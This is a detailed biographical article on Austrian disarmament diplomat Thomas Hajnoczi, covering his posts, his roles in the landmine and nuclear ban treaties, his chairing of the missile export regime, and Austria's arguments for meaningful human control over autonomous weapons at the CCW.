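# Thomas Hajnoczi, Austrian disarmament diplomat and ambassador in Geneva

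## What posts did Thomas Hajnoczi hold, and what did they involve?

Thomas Hajnoczi (born 1955) is a retired Austrian diplomat who worked on arms control, with long interruptions, between 1978 and 2020. He led Austria's delegations to the negotiations on the 1997 Mine Ban Convention, which prohibits anti-personnel landmines, and the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, according to *Thomas Hajnoczi*, a short profile by the European Leadership Network, a security policy network in which he takes part. He later headed the Austrian delegation at UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, at a time when Austria wanted a treaty on them.

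Hajnoczi was Austria's ambassador in Geneva, where much of the world's disarmament diplomacy takes place, for nearly five years. He also twice ran the department in Vienna that instructs the ambassador on what positions to argue for, first in the 1990s and again from about the start of 2018.

### From the ministry to Strasbourg, 1978 to 2013

Nearly all the dates before 2013 come from one press notice, *New Permanent Representative of Austria Presents Credentials to Director-General*, which the UN's Geneva office issued when Hajnoczi arrived. The notice has the usual disclaimer that it is not an official record, and it contains at least one error ("Arms Council" must be "arms control"), but its dates are consistent with later profiles of him.

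Hajnoczi took a doctorate in law at the University of Vienna, studied at the city's Diplomatic Academy in 1977 and joined the Foreign Ministry in 1978. In his first job, which was in disarmament, he worked on East-West relations and the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, the Cold War forum where the two blocs and neutral states such as Austria negotiated over security and human rights. He was then first secretary, a mid-level diplomatic rank, at the embassies in Budapest (1980 to 1982) and Oslo (1982 to 1986), before returning to the ministry to work in its department for international organisations until 1989.

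From 1989 to 1994 he was Austria's deputy permanent representative to the UN in New York, the second in command of its mission there. Austria held a seat on the Security Council in 1991 and 1992. In 1994 he became head of mission in Guatemala.

After that he headed the department for disarmament, arms control and nuclear affairs for the first time. UN Geneva gives no starting year but places the job before his next posting, so he held it sometime between 1994 and 1999. The landmine negotiations took place in the same years.

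For some fourteen years after that, he did not run disarmament policy day to day. He was ambassador to Norway from 1999 to 2003, then director for international security policy in Vienna until 2008. The Vienna job also covered policy planning and the European Union's Common Foreign and Security Policy, through which member governments coordinate their diplomacy. In January 2009 he moved to Strasbourg as permanent representative to the Council of Europe, which deals with human rights and the rule of law and whose statute excludes national defence. He moved to Geneva in April 2013.

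### What the ambassador in Geneva does

A permanent representative is the ambassador who heads a country's mission to an international organisation. In Geneva, one Austrian ambassador covers many organisations, and disarmament is only one part of the job. For example, Hajnoczi's successor, Elisabeth Tichy-Fisslberger, presided over the UN Human Rights Council in 2020 and over the UN Economic Commission for Europe from 2021, according to the curriculum vitae in the Diplomatic Academy of Vienna's *Elisabeth Tichy-Fisslberger*.

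Disarmament is a sizeable part of the Austrian mission's work in Geneva. The mission represents Austria in the Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states that exists to negotiate global disarmament treaties but has not completed one since its work on the nuclear test ban in the mid-1990s. It also covers the regular meetings of several weapons treaties. Hajnoczi led the delegation to the 2017 meeting on cluster munitions, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *List of Participants* (2017). Bigger countries split the work. The United Nations' *List of participants* (2019) for that year's talks on autonomous weapons includes a separate ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament for each of France, Germany and Italy. It lists none for Austria, whose Geneva staff at the talks were the mission's deputy head, a first secretary, an attaché and a colonel who served as military adviser.

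The director for disarmament works in the Foreign Ministry in Vienna. Ministers set the policy, and the director's department turns it into instructions for the ambassador in Geneva, drafts or clears the speeches, consults the defence ministry and decides which initiatives to push. The mission in Geneva delivers the statements, negotiates wording, looks for allies and reports back. A statement that an ambassador reads out is Austria's position, whatever the ambassador thinks of it. But a senior ambassador who knows the subject can shape his own instructions by proposing a line and asking Vienna to approve it. It is hard to tell from outside how often Hajnoczi did this, because such exchanges rarely become public.

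Alexander Kmentt was the director for most of Hajnoczi's time as ambassador. UN Geneva's *New Permanent Representative of Austria Presents Credentials to the Director-General*, published when Kmentt himself became ambassador in Geneva in 2025, lists him as director from 2011 to 2016 and again from 2021. Hajnoczi therefore did not hold the two posts at once, and Austrian policy on nuclear or autonomous weapons between 2013 and 2016 came from Kmentt's department.

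Their relation appears in the United Nations (2013) list of delegates to a preparatory meeting on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Kmentt, as director, led the Austrian delegation, and Hajnoczi, as permanent representative, came second. The United Nations list for the corresponding meeting in 2018 has the new ambassador as head and Hajnoczi, by then director, as her alternate. Who leads a delegation depends on protocol and on who happens to be in town, so it is a poor guide to who decided the policy.

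### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The relevant treaty for autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 and whose members meet in Geneva. The convention itself contains general rules on scope, membership and amendment but bans no weapons. The prohibitions are in protocols that each state accepts separately, and a state must accept at least two of them to join the convention.

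There are five protocols. Protocol I prohibits weapons that injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect. Protocol II restricts landmines and booby traps, and states tightened it in 1996. Protocol III deals with incendiary weapons, Protocol IV with blinding lasers, and Protocol V, from 2003, with unexploded munitions left after a war. Having separate protocols lets members add one on a new weapon without reopening the old ones. Since not every member has accepted every protocol, some protocols have their own meetings and officeholders. Hajnoczi, as ambassador, headed Austria's delegation to the seventeenth annual conference on the amended Protocol II, according to the United Nations list of participants.

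The difficulty is the consensus rule, which lets any one member state block a decision by objecting, however many others support it.

Blinding lasers are the standard example of the rule producing a ban. In October 1995, at a review conference in Vienna, the members adopted Protocol IV, which prohibits using or transferring laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. The definition is narrow, so lasers for range-finding or for disabling optical equipment remain lawful even if they incidentally blind somebody. The United States had opposed a ban until only weeks before the conference. Armies had hardly begun to field such weapons, so no government had to scrap an arsenal it relied on.

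At that same Vienna session, members failed to agree on stricter rules for landmines, which many armies had in stock and wanted to keep. Members needed further sessions, into May 1996, to agree on the amended Protocol II, which still allowed anti-personnel mines. This suggests that states can agree on a ban by consensus when the main military powers do not much want the weapon. Much of the later dispute is about whether autonomous weapons are more like lasers or mines in this respect.

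The rule applies at several stages of the work on autonomous weapons. CCW members created a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016 to discuss the subject, and it first met in 2017. The group has no authority to draft a treaty on its own. The member states set its task for the following year at their annual meeting, and the group reports back to them. According to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), the members decided on the group's work at their meeting of 22 to 24 November 2017, and the experts then held two sessions, in April and August 2018. Before drafting can begin, the members must agree on a negotiating mandate, and one objection is enough to block it.

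Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban, counted 84 countries at the April 2018 session. Wareham also noted in *Report on Activities* (2018) that Austria was among the states that proposed a negotiating mandate there. Hajnoczi had very probably returned to Vienna by then.

### The return to Vienna

No source gives the day he changed posts, but the range is fairly narrow. The list for the cluster munitions meeting still had him as permanent representative in Geneva on 19 September 2017. Tichy-Fisslberger took over that December, according to her curriculum vitae, and UN Geneva's *New Permanent Representative of Austria Presents Credentials to the Director-General* (2017) announced her arrival.

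The date Hajnoczi left his Geneva post is slightly unclear. He was president of the Mine Ban Convention's annual meeting for 2017, which closed shortly before Christmas, and the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Sixteenth Meeting of the States Parties* gives his title as "Ambassador of Austria to the United Nations in Geneva". The simplest explanation is that states had elected him president a year earlier, when he was ambassador, and he completed the presidency under that title while his successor was taking over the post.

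His second period as director probably began in the first months of 2018. That spring he attended the Non-Proliferation Treaty meeting as director for disarmament, arms control and non-proliferation. Kmentt had left for Brussels in 2016, and for at least about a year neither man was director.

As director, he went to Geneva for the autonomous weapons talks in March and August 2019, heading an Austrian delegation of seven that included two defence ministry advisers. The deputy head of the Geneva mission was his alternate. Many other countries, including Belgium, Canada and Greece, had their ambassadors in Geneva lead their delegations. Austria's decision to send its director suggests that it took the subject seriously, though he also knew the forum better than almost anyone else it could have sent.

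### The missile regime

Hajnoczi retired in October 2020, two months after he turned 65 (Mizukawa, 2020, *Thomas Hajnoczi, who led establishment of nuclear ban treaty*). Yet the European Leadership Network lists him as chair of the Missile Technology Control Regime from 2020 to 2021, a post normally held by a serving official.

Seven states founded the regime in 1987 to restrict exports of missiles and missile technology, and it now has 35 members. It originally covered missiles that can carry 500 kilograms over more than 300 kilometres, roughly what is needed to deliver a simple nuclear warhead. Members later extended it to systems that could deliver biological and chemical weapons. There is a strong presumption that members will refuse to export complete missiles and their major components, but they decide case by case on materials and parts with civilian uses, such as propellants. The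 rules are voluntary and carry no penalties, and here too decisions need consensus. The chair, which rotates between countries, leads contacts with states outside the regime and presides over the yearly plenary meeting.

The dates are compatible. Dell Higgie, the New Zealand diplomat who chaired the regime before him, wrote in a newsletter that the chair would pass to Austria in October 2020 and then to Russia (Higgie, *Missile Technology Control Regime*). So Austria's year began in the month Hajnoczi left the ministry, and he served it as a retired ambassador. *Missile Proliferation Poses Global Risk* (Davenport and Kim, 2021) reports that he answered a journalist's questions as chair on 17 May 2021. When Russia opened the next plenary in Sochi on 6 October 2021, its deputy foreign minister thanked Austria and "Ambassador Hajnoczi personally" as the previous chair (Ryabkov, 2021, *Address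 by Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs of the Russian Federation*). The Austrian ministry evidently wanted him to do the job after his retirement, though none of these sources gives the terms.

Hajnoczi seems never to have presided over a plenary as chair, since the arms research institute SIPRI listed the 2020 plenary under Austria as postponed to 2021, and Ryabkov spoke in Sochi of a two-year break. The pandemic had also stopped visits to non-members. In a May 2021 exchange with Davenport and Kim, where he spoke in a personal capacity, Hajnoczi said he hoped to resume the visits that summer. He also told them that missile-based power projection was "on the rise" and that the regime did not cover all hypersonic technology. He pointed to the boom in commercial spaceflight as well, because a rocket that launches satellites shares much of its technology with one that delivers a warhead.

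### After retirement

On 1 January 2021, while he was still chairing the missile regime, Hajnoczi became an executive adviser to Mayors for Peace, an association of cities that works to abolish nuclear weapons and is chaired by the mayor of Hiroshima. Mizukawa reported that the foundation that runs its secretariat wanted his negotiating experience and contacts for its work on the nuclear ban treaty, and that it had three other executive advisers. He was to work from abroad. The European Leadership Network's undated profile still lists him as an adviser, but there is no recent confirmation that he holds the position today.

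His role at the British American Security Information Council (BASIC) is easier to establish. BASIC is a small London think tank on nuclear disarmament and security, with 13 employees in 2024. He became a trustee on 15 February 2022, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees British American Security Information Council*, part of the official charity register for England and Wales. Open Charities' *British American Security Information Council*, which reproduces the register, lists him alongside two trustees who joined in December 2025, and BASIC's *Our People* still listed him as a board member in July 2026.

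## What did he do for the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons?

Hajnoczi led Austria's delegation in both negotiations. In 1997 Austria wrote the draft that became the Mine Ban Convention, and he chaired the working group on its definitions. In 2017 he negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, after his colleague Alexander Kmentt had done much of the work to build support for it.

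### Why supporters of a landmine ban left the CCW

An anti-personnel mine goes off under whoever steps on it, sometimes decades after the fighting has stopped. The case for a ban rested on two old principles of the laws of war: armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, and they must not use weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. By the spring of 1996 more than 40 states favoured a total ban. But members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had to decide by consensus, and in May they could agree only on tighter restrictions.

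Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, describe widespread dismay at this result. Both later took part in the treaty negotiations for the International Committee of the Red Cross. Canada offered to host a meeting of states that wanted a ban, and fifty, including Austria, came to Ottawa as full participants in October 1996. At the close, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the governments present by inviting all states to return before the end of 1997 and sign a treaty.

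A government that wanted to keep its mines could hold out for exceptions in the CCW, but in the new process it could only argue for them or stay away. According to the Arms Control Association's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban*, many supporters of a ban preferred that the United States miss the final talks rather than try to change the text substantially. Campaigners against autonomous weapons later cited the new process as a precedent.

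The United States had wanted to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, where Russia and China, the leading mine producers, were members. But that body also needs consensus, and *111 States Consider Draft Treaty Banning Anti-Personnel Landmines* (Walkling, 1997) reported that its 1997 agenda did not mention a landmine ban. There was little prospect that year of a ban that included the major powers.

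### Austria's draft

A few weeks after Axworthy's speech, Austria circulated a complete draft treaty. It drew on the CCW talks and on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which outlaws possessing a weapon as well as using it. The Austrian text likewise prohibited developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring and using anti-personnel mines. Representatives of 111 governments discussed it in Vienna in February 1997, and Austria issued a second version on 14 March. Maslen and Herby trace how the main terms changed:

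| | First draft, late 1996 | Second draft, March 1997 | Treaty, September 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Mines "primarily designed" to explode when a person is near | "Primarily" removed | "Primarily" left out |
| Destroying stockpiles | 1 year, with 1 more possible | 3 years | 4 years |
| Clearing mines in the ground | 5 years, with 2 more possible | 10 years for minefields, no deadline elsewhere | 10 years, with extensions of up to 10 years at a time |

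Removing "primarily" from the definition closed a loophole that would have let a government keep a mine that kills people by claiming that the mine had another main purpose.

The final treaty left out the first draft's inspection system, under which any member could have demanded an inspection anywhere on another member's territory and a board of experts could have ordered it within 24 hours. Walkling reported that no delegate in Vienna supported verification of any sort, but Maslen and Herby recall a split between states that wanted detailed checks and states that thought a humanitarian treaty could do without them. Their account is more believable, since Germany later hosted a separate meeting on verification in April. The treaty relies instead on reports from its members and, where there are doubts, on fact-finding missions.

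In June, 97 states endorsed a declaration in Brussels that sent Austria's third draft to a final conference in Oslo. Only states that had endorsed the declaration could vote there, and a two-thirds majority was enough if consensus failed. The United States asked for exceptions for Korea and for mines packaged with other munitions, and the conference refused both. The conference finished in under three weeks, and 122 governments signed the treaty that December. Much of its wording still came from Austria's second draft.

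### Hajnoczi's part in 1997

A footnote in *The Ottawa Process and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty* (1998) gives the clearest evidence of what Hajnoczi himself did. He chaired the Definitions Working Group in Oslo, which held a long discussion of a clarification that Canada and Australia had argued for hardest. He then stated the understanding the group had reached, and the participants agreed to it. When he reported it to the Committee of the Whole, which included all the delegations, nobody objected. A chair's statement like this records how the negotiators read the text without changing it.

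The definitions determined how much the treaty would cover. The negotiators accepted, for example, that it also prohibits improvised devices that work as anti-personnel mines. A harder case was the anti-vehicle mine fitted with a device that sets it off when somebody tampers with it. The treaty permits such mines, but several states argued that one with a device so sensitive that a mere touch triggers it should count as an anti-personnel mine, since otherwise an innocent passer-by would have no protection.

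It is less clear how much of the Austrian draft was his. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's website describes him as one of the first diplomats to work on the text, and its press notice on the 2017 meeting calls him a key figure in the process. Both descriptions concern his year as the convention's president, when some generous praise was to be expected, but they are consistent with his having headed the delegation. He is also thought to have co-written a chapter called "The Ban Treaty" in *To Walk Without Fear*, a 1998 collection in which, according to civilresistance.info, campaigners, diplomats and academics wrote about the process.

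### His 2013 speech and his presidency

Hajnoczi returned to the subject as ambassador in Geneva, speaking for Austria to the convention's members on 2 December 2013. In the speech, *Statement by Austria* (Hajnoczi, 2013), he said that a norm had emerged under which the only answer to anti-personnel mines "is their total ban". He passed on the Austrian foreign minister's concern about confirmed or alleged mine use in the member states Yemen, Sudan, South Sudan and Turkey. He also complained that too many countries were asking for more time to clear their mines, and said that extensions should not become the rule.

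The members elected him president on 1 December 2016, and he served until their Vienna meeting in December 2017. A president can speak for the convention and chair its meetings but cannot enforce it. In April 2017 the convention issued his condemnation of mine use in Yemen. He chaired the Vienna meeting, which drew more than 520 participants. They expressed concern that improvised mines had pushed casualties to their highest level since the 1990s, and called for faster clearance to rid the world of mines by 2025, a goal that was missed.

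In 2013 he had also welcomed Poland, whose membership meant every EU country attended as a full party for the first time. Poland, Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have since left, citing the security situation in their region. Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined, and the convention now has 162 members, as ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reported.

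These countries used a withdrawal clause that the negotiators had argued over in 1997. Austria's first draft let a state leave on 90 days' notice, while some governments wanted no right to leave at all. The final treaty requires six months' notice, and a state that is at war when that period ends cannot leave until the war is over. Because it was at war, Ukraine could not leave as Poland did. It told the UN that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not allow.

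### The humanitarian case against nuclear weapons

The campaign for a nuclear ban applied the reasoning behind the landmine ban to nuclear weapons, which governments had mostly discussed in terms of deterrence. Its supporters began with what a nuclear explosion does to people and asked whether anyone could lawfully use such a weapon. They added that the effects would cross borders. *Understanding the Ban Treaty* (Ifft, 2017) mentions research suggesting that even a medium-sized nuclear war could disrupt the world's climate and severely damage agriculture. On this view, countries without nuclear weapons have as much at stake as those with them and need not wait for the nuclear-armed countries before making a law.

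In 2024, when he had retired and no longer spoke for the ministry, Hajnoczi said in *On Article 6 and 7 of the TPNW*, a recorded speech to a Japanese anti-nuclear conference, that no legal instrument on nuclear weapons before 2017 had included language on their effects (Hajnoczi, 2024). This overstates the case, because the preamble of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty refers to the devastation that a nuclear war would bring, and the 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone describes the weapons' effects on civilians. But he was right that the earlier treaties, unlike the 2017 treaty, contained no duty to help the victims.

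Kmentt has the stronger claim to the political groundwork. According to the European Leadership Network's *Alexander Kmentt*, he organised a December 2014 conference in Vienna on what nuclear weapons do to people. He also developed the Humanitarian Pledge, a promise to work towards closing the legal gap on these weapons. It won formal support from 135 states. In 2016 a UN working group in Geneva recommended negotiations, and that December the General Assembly authorised them by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions. By then Kmentt had moved to Brussels.

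A speaker's biography from Medact, a British health charity, also credits Hajnoczi with a "prominent role" in the humanitarian initiative. This is plausible for Austria's ambassador in Geneva, but the biography gives no details.

### The 2017 conference and the word "hibakusha"

About 130 governments took part in the negotiations at the UN in New York, which ran for a week in March 2017 and then from 15 June to 7 July. The conference president, Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica, produced the first draft on 22 May (Burroughs 2017, *Key Issues in Negotiations for a Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty*). Hajnoczi represented Austria, which was a vice-chair. A vice-chair usually helps the president run a conference, but the role does not give a country control of the text. Austria was therefore in a weaker position than in 1997, when other governments had worked from its draft.

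His most visible effort was to get "hibakusha", the Japanese term for the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, into the preamble. On the second day he told a Japanese reporter that he wanted the word included and would ask other countries to support this. Mizukawa (2017), in *Austria to propose “hibakusha” be included in preamble of treaty*, added that anti-nuclear groups hoped the word would help draw Japan into the talks.

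The Japan Times (2017) reported that Whyte Gómez's draft mentioned the survivors and that the June revision also mentioned indigenous peoples harmed by nuclear activities. The final preamble refers to the "unacceptable suffering" of the victims, followed by "hibakusha" in brackets. Hajnoczi evidently helped, since he raised the matter eight weeks before the first draft appeared. But the survivors also wanted the word included, and there is no sign that he met much resistance. Japan stayed out of the talks and has not joined the treaty.

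The conference adopted the treaty on 7 July by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands, the only NATO member present, voted against it, and Singapore abstained (Burroughs 2017, *The Nuclear Ban Treaty*). The treaty came into force in January 2021, and Kmentt presided over the first meeting of its members in 2022.

### Whether a ban works without the major powers

None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons. An obvious objection is that a ban signed only by countries without the weapons removes none of them. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reported that on the first day of the talks about a dozen diplomats, led by the American ambassador Nikki Haley, protested outside the hall that the world's "bad actors" would never comply. Arms Control Wonk's *The 1st Nuclear Ban Draft is Out* (2017) favours eliminating nuclear weapons but raises the concern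 that the ban would take money and attention away from practical obstacles to cutting arsenals.

Supporters reply that the treaty works by stigmatizing nuclear weapons. According to a book review from the Arms Control Association, none of the negotiators expected it to eliminate nuclear weapons quickly. They hoped governments would find it harder over time to defend owning a weapon that most countries had outlawed. Two earlier weapons bans are precedents of a sort. Maslen and Herby point out that two major powers voted against the 1899 ban on dum-dum bullets, which expand inside the body, and that some states took decades to ratify the 1925 ban on using poison gas. The great majority of states still observed both bans.

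Landmines are the supporters' best modern example. Hajnoczi opened the Vienna meeting in December 2017 on behalf of the foreign minister and said the stigma created by the landmine treaty reached "well beyond its States Parties" (Austria, 2017). He noted that the trade in anti-personnel mines had practically stopped and that only a handful of countries still used them. The United States, Russia and China had never joined the treaty. Since then Russia has used mines widely in Ukraine, and five of the treaty's members have decided they may need them. The stigma seems to have held best among countries that did not expect a land war.

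Any such effect is harder to show for nuclear weapons. No country has used one in war since 1945, so the treaty could not have reduced their use. Members of the Mine Ban Convention have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, while the nuclear treaty has not yet led any country to dismantle a warhead. Nuclear-armed states also rely on these weapons for their security far more than most armies ever relied on mines. The treaty may still affect opinion in countries allied with nuclear-armed states, such as Japan, but that would take a long time to show.

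The nuclear weapons ban treaty is still attracting members. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) puts the number of countries that have joined or are in the process of joining at 101. That includes countries that have signed but not ratified. A little over 70 countries were full members in 2025.

In his 2024 speech Hajnoczi conceded that a treaty binds only the states that join it. But he argued that the countries that had used or tested nuclear weapons, which he called "perpetrator states", still owed the victims reparation under general international law. He also described plans for an international trust fund to which non-members could contribute. The nuclear ban treaty's first review conference, which ended in New York on 4 December 2026, agreed on help for communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off creating the fund, according to Arete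 News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

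## What position did Austria take on autonomous weapons while he was ambassador in Geneva?

Austria argued that people must keep meaningful control over the use of force, and that the laws of war already required this. It did not call for a ban in these years, though by 2016 it wanted states to suspend work that might pre-empt the talks.

Hajnoczi's name does not appear on any known Austrian statement about autonomous weapons from his time as ambassador. Kmentt's department wrote the policy until 2016 and Hajnoczi's mission presented it, so crediting the position to Austria is safer than crediting it to either man.

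### How the subject reached the CCW

Governments first took up autonomous weapons as a human rights question. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, issued a report on them. He called for a moratorium and for a high-level panel to propose international rules, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigning at the UN in New York* (2013). The Human Rights Council in Geneva debated the weapons on 30 May, a few weeks after Hajnoczi arrived. Wareham lists Austria among the twenty countries that spoke that day.

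In October Austria raised the subject in New York, in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *More states speak out at UN* (2013), Austria said that fully autonomous weapons might become available "in a not too distant future" and asked UN forums to take up the legal implications urgently. It wanted any use of them to comply with the rules on proportionate force and on telling civilians from combatants. This request was fairly cautious compared with that of Costa Rica, which asked states in the same committee to consider national moratoria and to discuss an eventual prohibition.

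Heyns thought no single forum could deal with all the issues. But France, which was about to chair the annual meeting of the CCW, proposed holding talks there, and the United States and Britain agreed. The CCW had military and legal experts, and its members included states that were developing the technology, each of which could block a decision. The Americans said they supported an "informal, exploratory discussion", and in November 2013 the members decided to hold an informal four-day meeting of experts the following year.

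### Human control over each attack

Delegations from 87 countries came to the first meeting, from 13 to 16 May 2014. Most of those that spoke stressed meaningful human control over targeting and attack decisions, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) reported. Austria was one of five countries, with Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland, that made strong statements about the need for human control over individual attacks, according to *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* (2015) by the British campaign group Article 36.

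The words "individual attacks" matter because a commander can control an operation without anyone deciding on any particular strike. For example, a commander might send out a weapon for a week to destroy any armoured vehicle it finds in a district. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argued that control over the operation is not enough. The Dutch government disagreed, saying that people could exercise enough control in what it called "the wider loop", by programming the type of target and deciding to deploy the weapon.

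Austria also asked who would be legally responsible when "the autonomous decision of a machine is at the root of the crime". *Keeping Control* (Kayser and Denk, 2017), a survey of European positions for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, found that governments disagreed on this question. Norway could foresee cases in which no one could be held responsible. The Netherlands saw no gap in responsibility as long as a person decided to deploy the weapon. Switzerland said the answer depended on the state of mind the law required for the crime. That seems right, because a commander who neither intended nor foresaw an unlawful strike may be hard to convict, even though the state remains liable for it.

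Austria defined autonomous weapons very broadly, as any that could function with "a lesser degree of human manipulation and control, or none at all". This would have included many weapons that armies already had. SIPRI noted that both Austria and Germany wanted something more substantive in due course. France later confined the term to weapons with a total absence of human supervision. Britain reserved "autonomous" for machines that can understand higher-level intent, and concluded that lethal autonomous weapons "do not, and may never, exist", so a ban using its definition would have covered no existing weapons.

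In October 2014 Austria told the First Committee that it strongly doubted whether autonomous weapons could comply with international law. It added that they might make states readier to use force, spread to irresponsible users and start a new arms race. These dangers would remain even if the weapons hit only lawful targets.

### The 2015 working paper

Austria was one of five countries that submitted papers before the second meeting, held from 13 to 17 April 2015. Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers and other documents submitted to the 2015 CCW Meeting* (2015) lists the Austrian paper as *The concept of "meaningful human control"*.

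Austria's main argument, as Kayser and Denk quote it, was that the concept should "not be seen as introducing a new legal norm" but as a way of evaluating autonomous weapons against existing international humanitarian law (the laws of war). Austria held that the need for some human control could be derived from that law.

Austria based its argument on three rules. Distinction, which had also supported the landmine ban, requires attackers to distinguish between civilians and combatants. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires feasible steps to spare civilians, including calling off an attack when the facts change. Austria stressed that applying these rules takes human judgement. If a weapon attacks without any, nobody has made the assessments the law demands. Austria therefore said that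 weapons without meaningful human control "are in contravention to international humanitarian law". Kayser and Denk place this sentence in 2014 in one passage and in the 2015 paper in another.

Switzerland gave some support to this reading in its own paper, pointing out that the rule on precaution addresses "those who plan or decide upon" an attack, so the drafters evidently had people in mind.

This was a shrewd argument in a body that needs consensus, because a government could accept it without taking on new obligations. But it also helped opponents of a treaty, because the need for another agreement is less obvious if existing law already rules out uncontrolled weapons. Britain maintained that existing law was sufficient and a ban unnecessary.

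The legal argument also depends on what machines can do. France said that a machine would not necessarily violate the law by selecting a target and opening fire, and that future systems might comply with the law. The Czech Republic thought that machines could eventually apply the rules better than soldiers do. Greece asked the 2015 meeting what legal basis a prohibition would have if they did. The only one it could think of was the Martens Clause, a provision from 1899 under which the laws of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still apply where no treaty does, and it doubted that this was a sufficient basis for new law.

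Austria wanted the CCW to examine meaningful human control, national reviews of new weapons and the Martens Clause. In the closing session it asked members to set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which it said would provide "a more authoritative basis for the work". Wareham counted at least a dozen states in favour of the group.

### Testing the standard on missile defence

The Dutch Goalkeeper and the American Phalanx are guns that protect a ship from incoming missiles. Radar detects the missile, and a computer tracks it and aims the gun. In automatic mode, the gun can open fire while an operator watches and can stop it. A missile flying low over the sea may leave the crew only seconds to react, so navies automated the job.

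Most governments did not object to these systems. The Netherlands said that the Goalkeeper and the Patriot, a land-based air defence missile, operated "without raising any legal or moral question". The Holy See gave the fullest description of adequate control of any European state. It required that a supervisor be able to switch off the autonomous mode at any time, that the surroundings be closed off and known, and that the machine behave in known ways, which excludes software that keeps learning. These systems meet the conditions fairly well, and a ship's gun firing at missiles over open water comes close to meeting all of them.

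It is harder to say whether anyone controls the individual attack. If each burst of fire is an attack, the operator has chosen none of them and has at most a few seconds to intervene. The gun passes the test only if switching it on, for a limited time and against one kind of target, counts as control over the shots that follow. Norway accepted this for highly automatic systems with tight limits on where and for how long they operate. On that view, the gun could still fail if its crew set it up beside a busy airport or programmed it to fire at people.

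Requiring an operator to approve every shot would not be enough either. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, argued that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, has no substantive control. This had already happened in March 2003, when an American Patriot crew near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen, after the system classified the aircraft as an incoming missile.

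In 2015 Austria's delegation asked Jean-Marc Rickli, one of the invited experts, about offensive and defensive uses of autonomous weapons. There has since been pressure to loosen the limits on defensive systems. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), says that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under supervision. But it warns of a trend towards looser constraints on where and against what they may be used.

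### Is the term too vague?

The disagreement over a ship's gun may help explain why several delegations disliked the phrase "meaningful human control". France told the 2015 meeting that it was "too vague", and India said its doubts had deepened since the year before. Switzerland, which favoured human control, said that words such as "meaningful" and "appropriate" had no meaning by themselves. Even Pakistan, which wanted a ban, said it was confused by the phrase.

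The standard was vague enough to support opposite conclusions. Israel told the meeting that human judgement would be an integral part of introducing any such weapon, because people would design, program, test and approve it. If that is enough, almost any weapon meets the standard. Campaigners, however, thought that requiring meaningful human control amounted to banning fully autonomous weapons.

Article 36, the group that coined the phrase "meaningful human control", replied that it was a way to structure the debate. In its *Remarks to session on 'Characteristics of LAWS'* (2015), the group proposed that states should not develop or use a weapon unless they could demonstrate such control over it. This at least puts the burden of proof on the government that wants the weapon. *Filling the Empty Box*, published by the European Society of International Law, defends the phrase because its "constructive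 ambiguity" may help bridge differences between states. The phrase also lets states discuss how much control people should have without first agreeing where automation ends and autonomy begins.

These replies are convincing for the stage the talks had reached. A discussion can begin without a finished definition, and the laws of war contain other open-ended standards, such as the ban on "excessive" harm to civilians, which armies apply every day. The American alternative, "appropriate levels of human judgment", was no more precise. The drafters of a treaty, however, would have to specify at least whether control applies to each attack and what the operator must know, and governments that used the same phrase did not agree on those points.

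In 2016 Britain called the concept of meaningful human control too subjective and proposed "intelligent partnership" instead, but in 2017 it described meaningful human control as a key concept that needed a definition.

### From informal meetings to a formal group

In November 2015, the CCW's members arranged a third informal meeting instead of the Group of Governmental Experts that Austria wanted. The mandate was much like the earlier ones, but according to Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning and killer robots* (2015), the experts could now agree by consensus on recommendations for the CCW's review conference at the end of 2016.

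At the third meeting, in April 2016, Austria made its most far-reaching request of the period, asking states to immediately "refrain from, or suspend, activities which risk to prejudge the outcome" of the discussion. It said this would avoid creating accomplished facts. The request was close to the moratorium Heyns had proposed three years earlier, though Austria did not specify which activities it meant. Spain had called a moratorium premature in 2014, and the Netherlands told the 2016 meeting that one would be unfeasible, mainly because most of the technology came from civilian work such as self-driving cars.

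Austria also warned, "We risk crossing a very dangerous threshold." Nine years later, at UN consultations in New York, Austria (2025) said that humanity was "in the process of passing a defining threshold".

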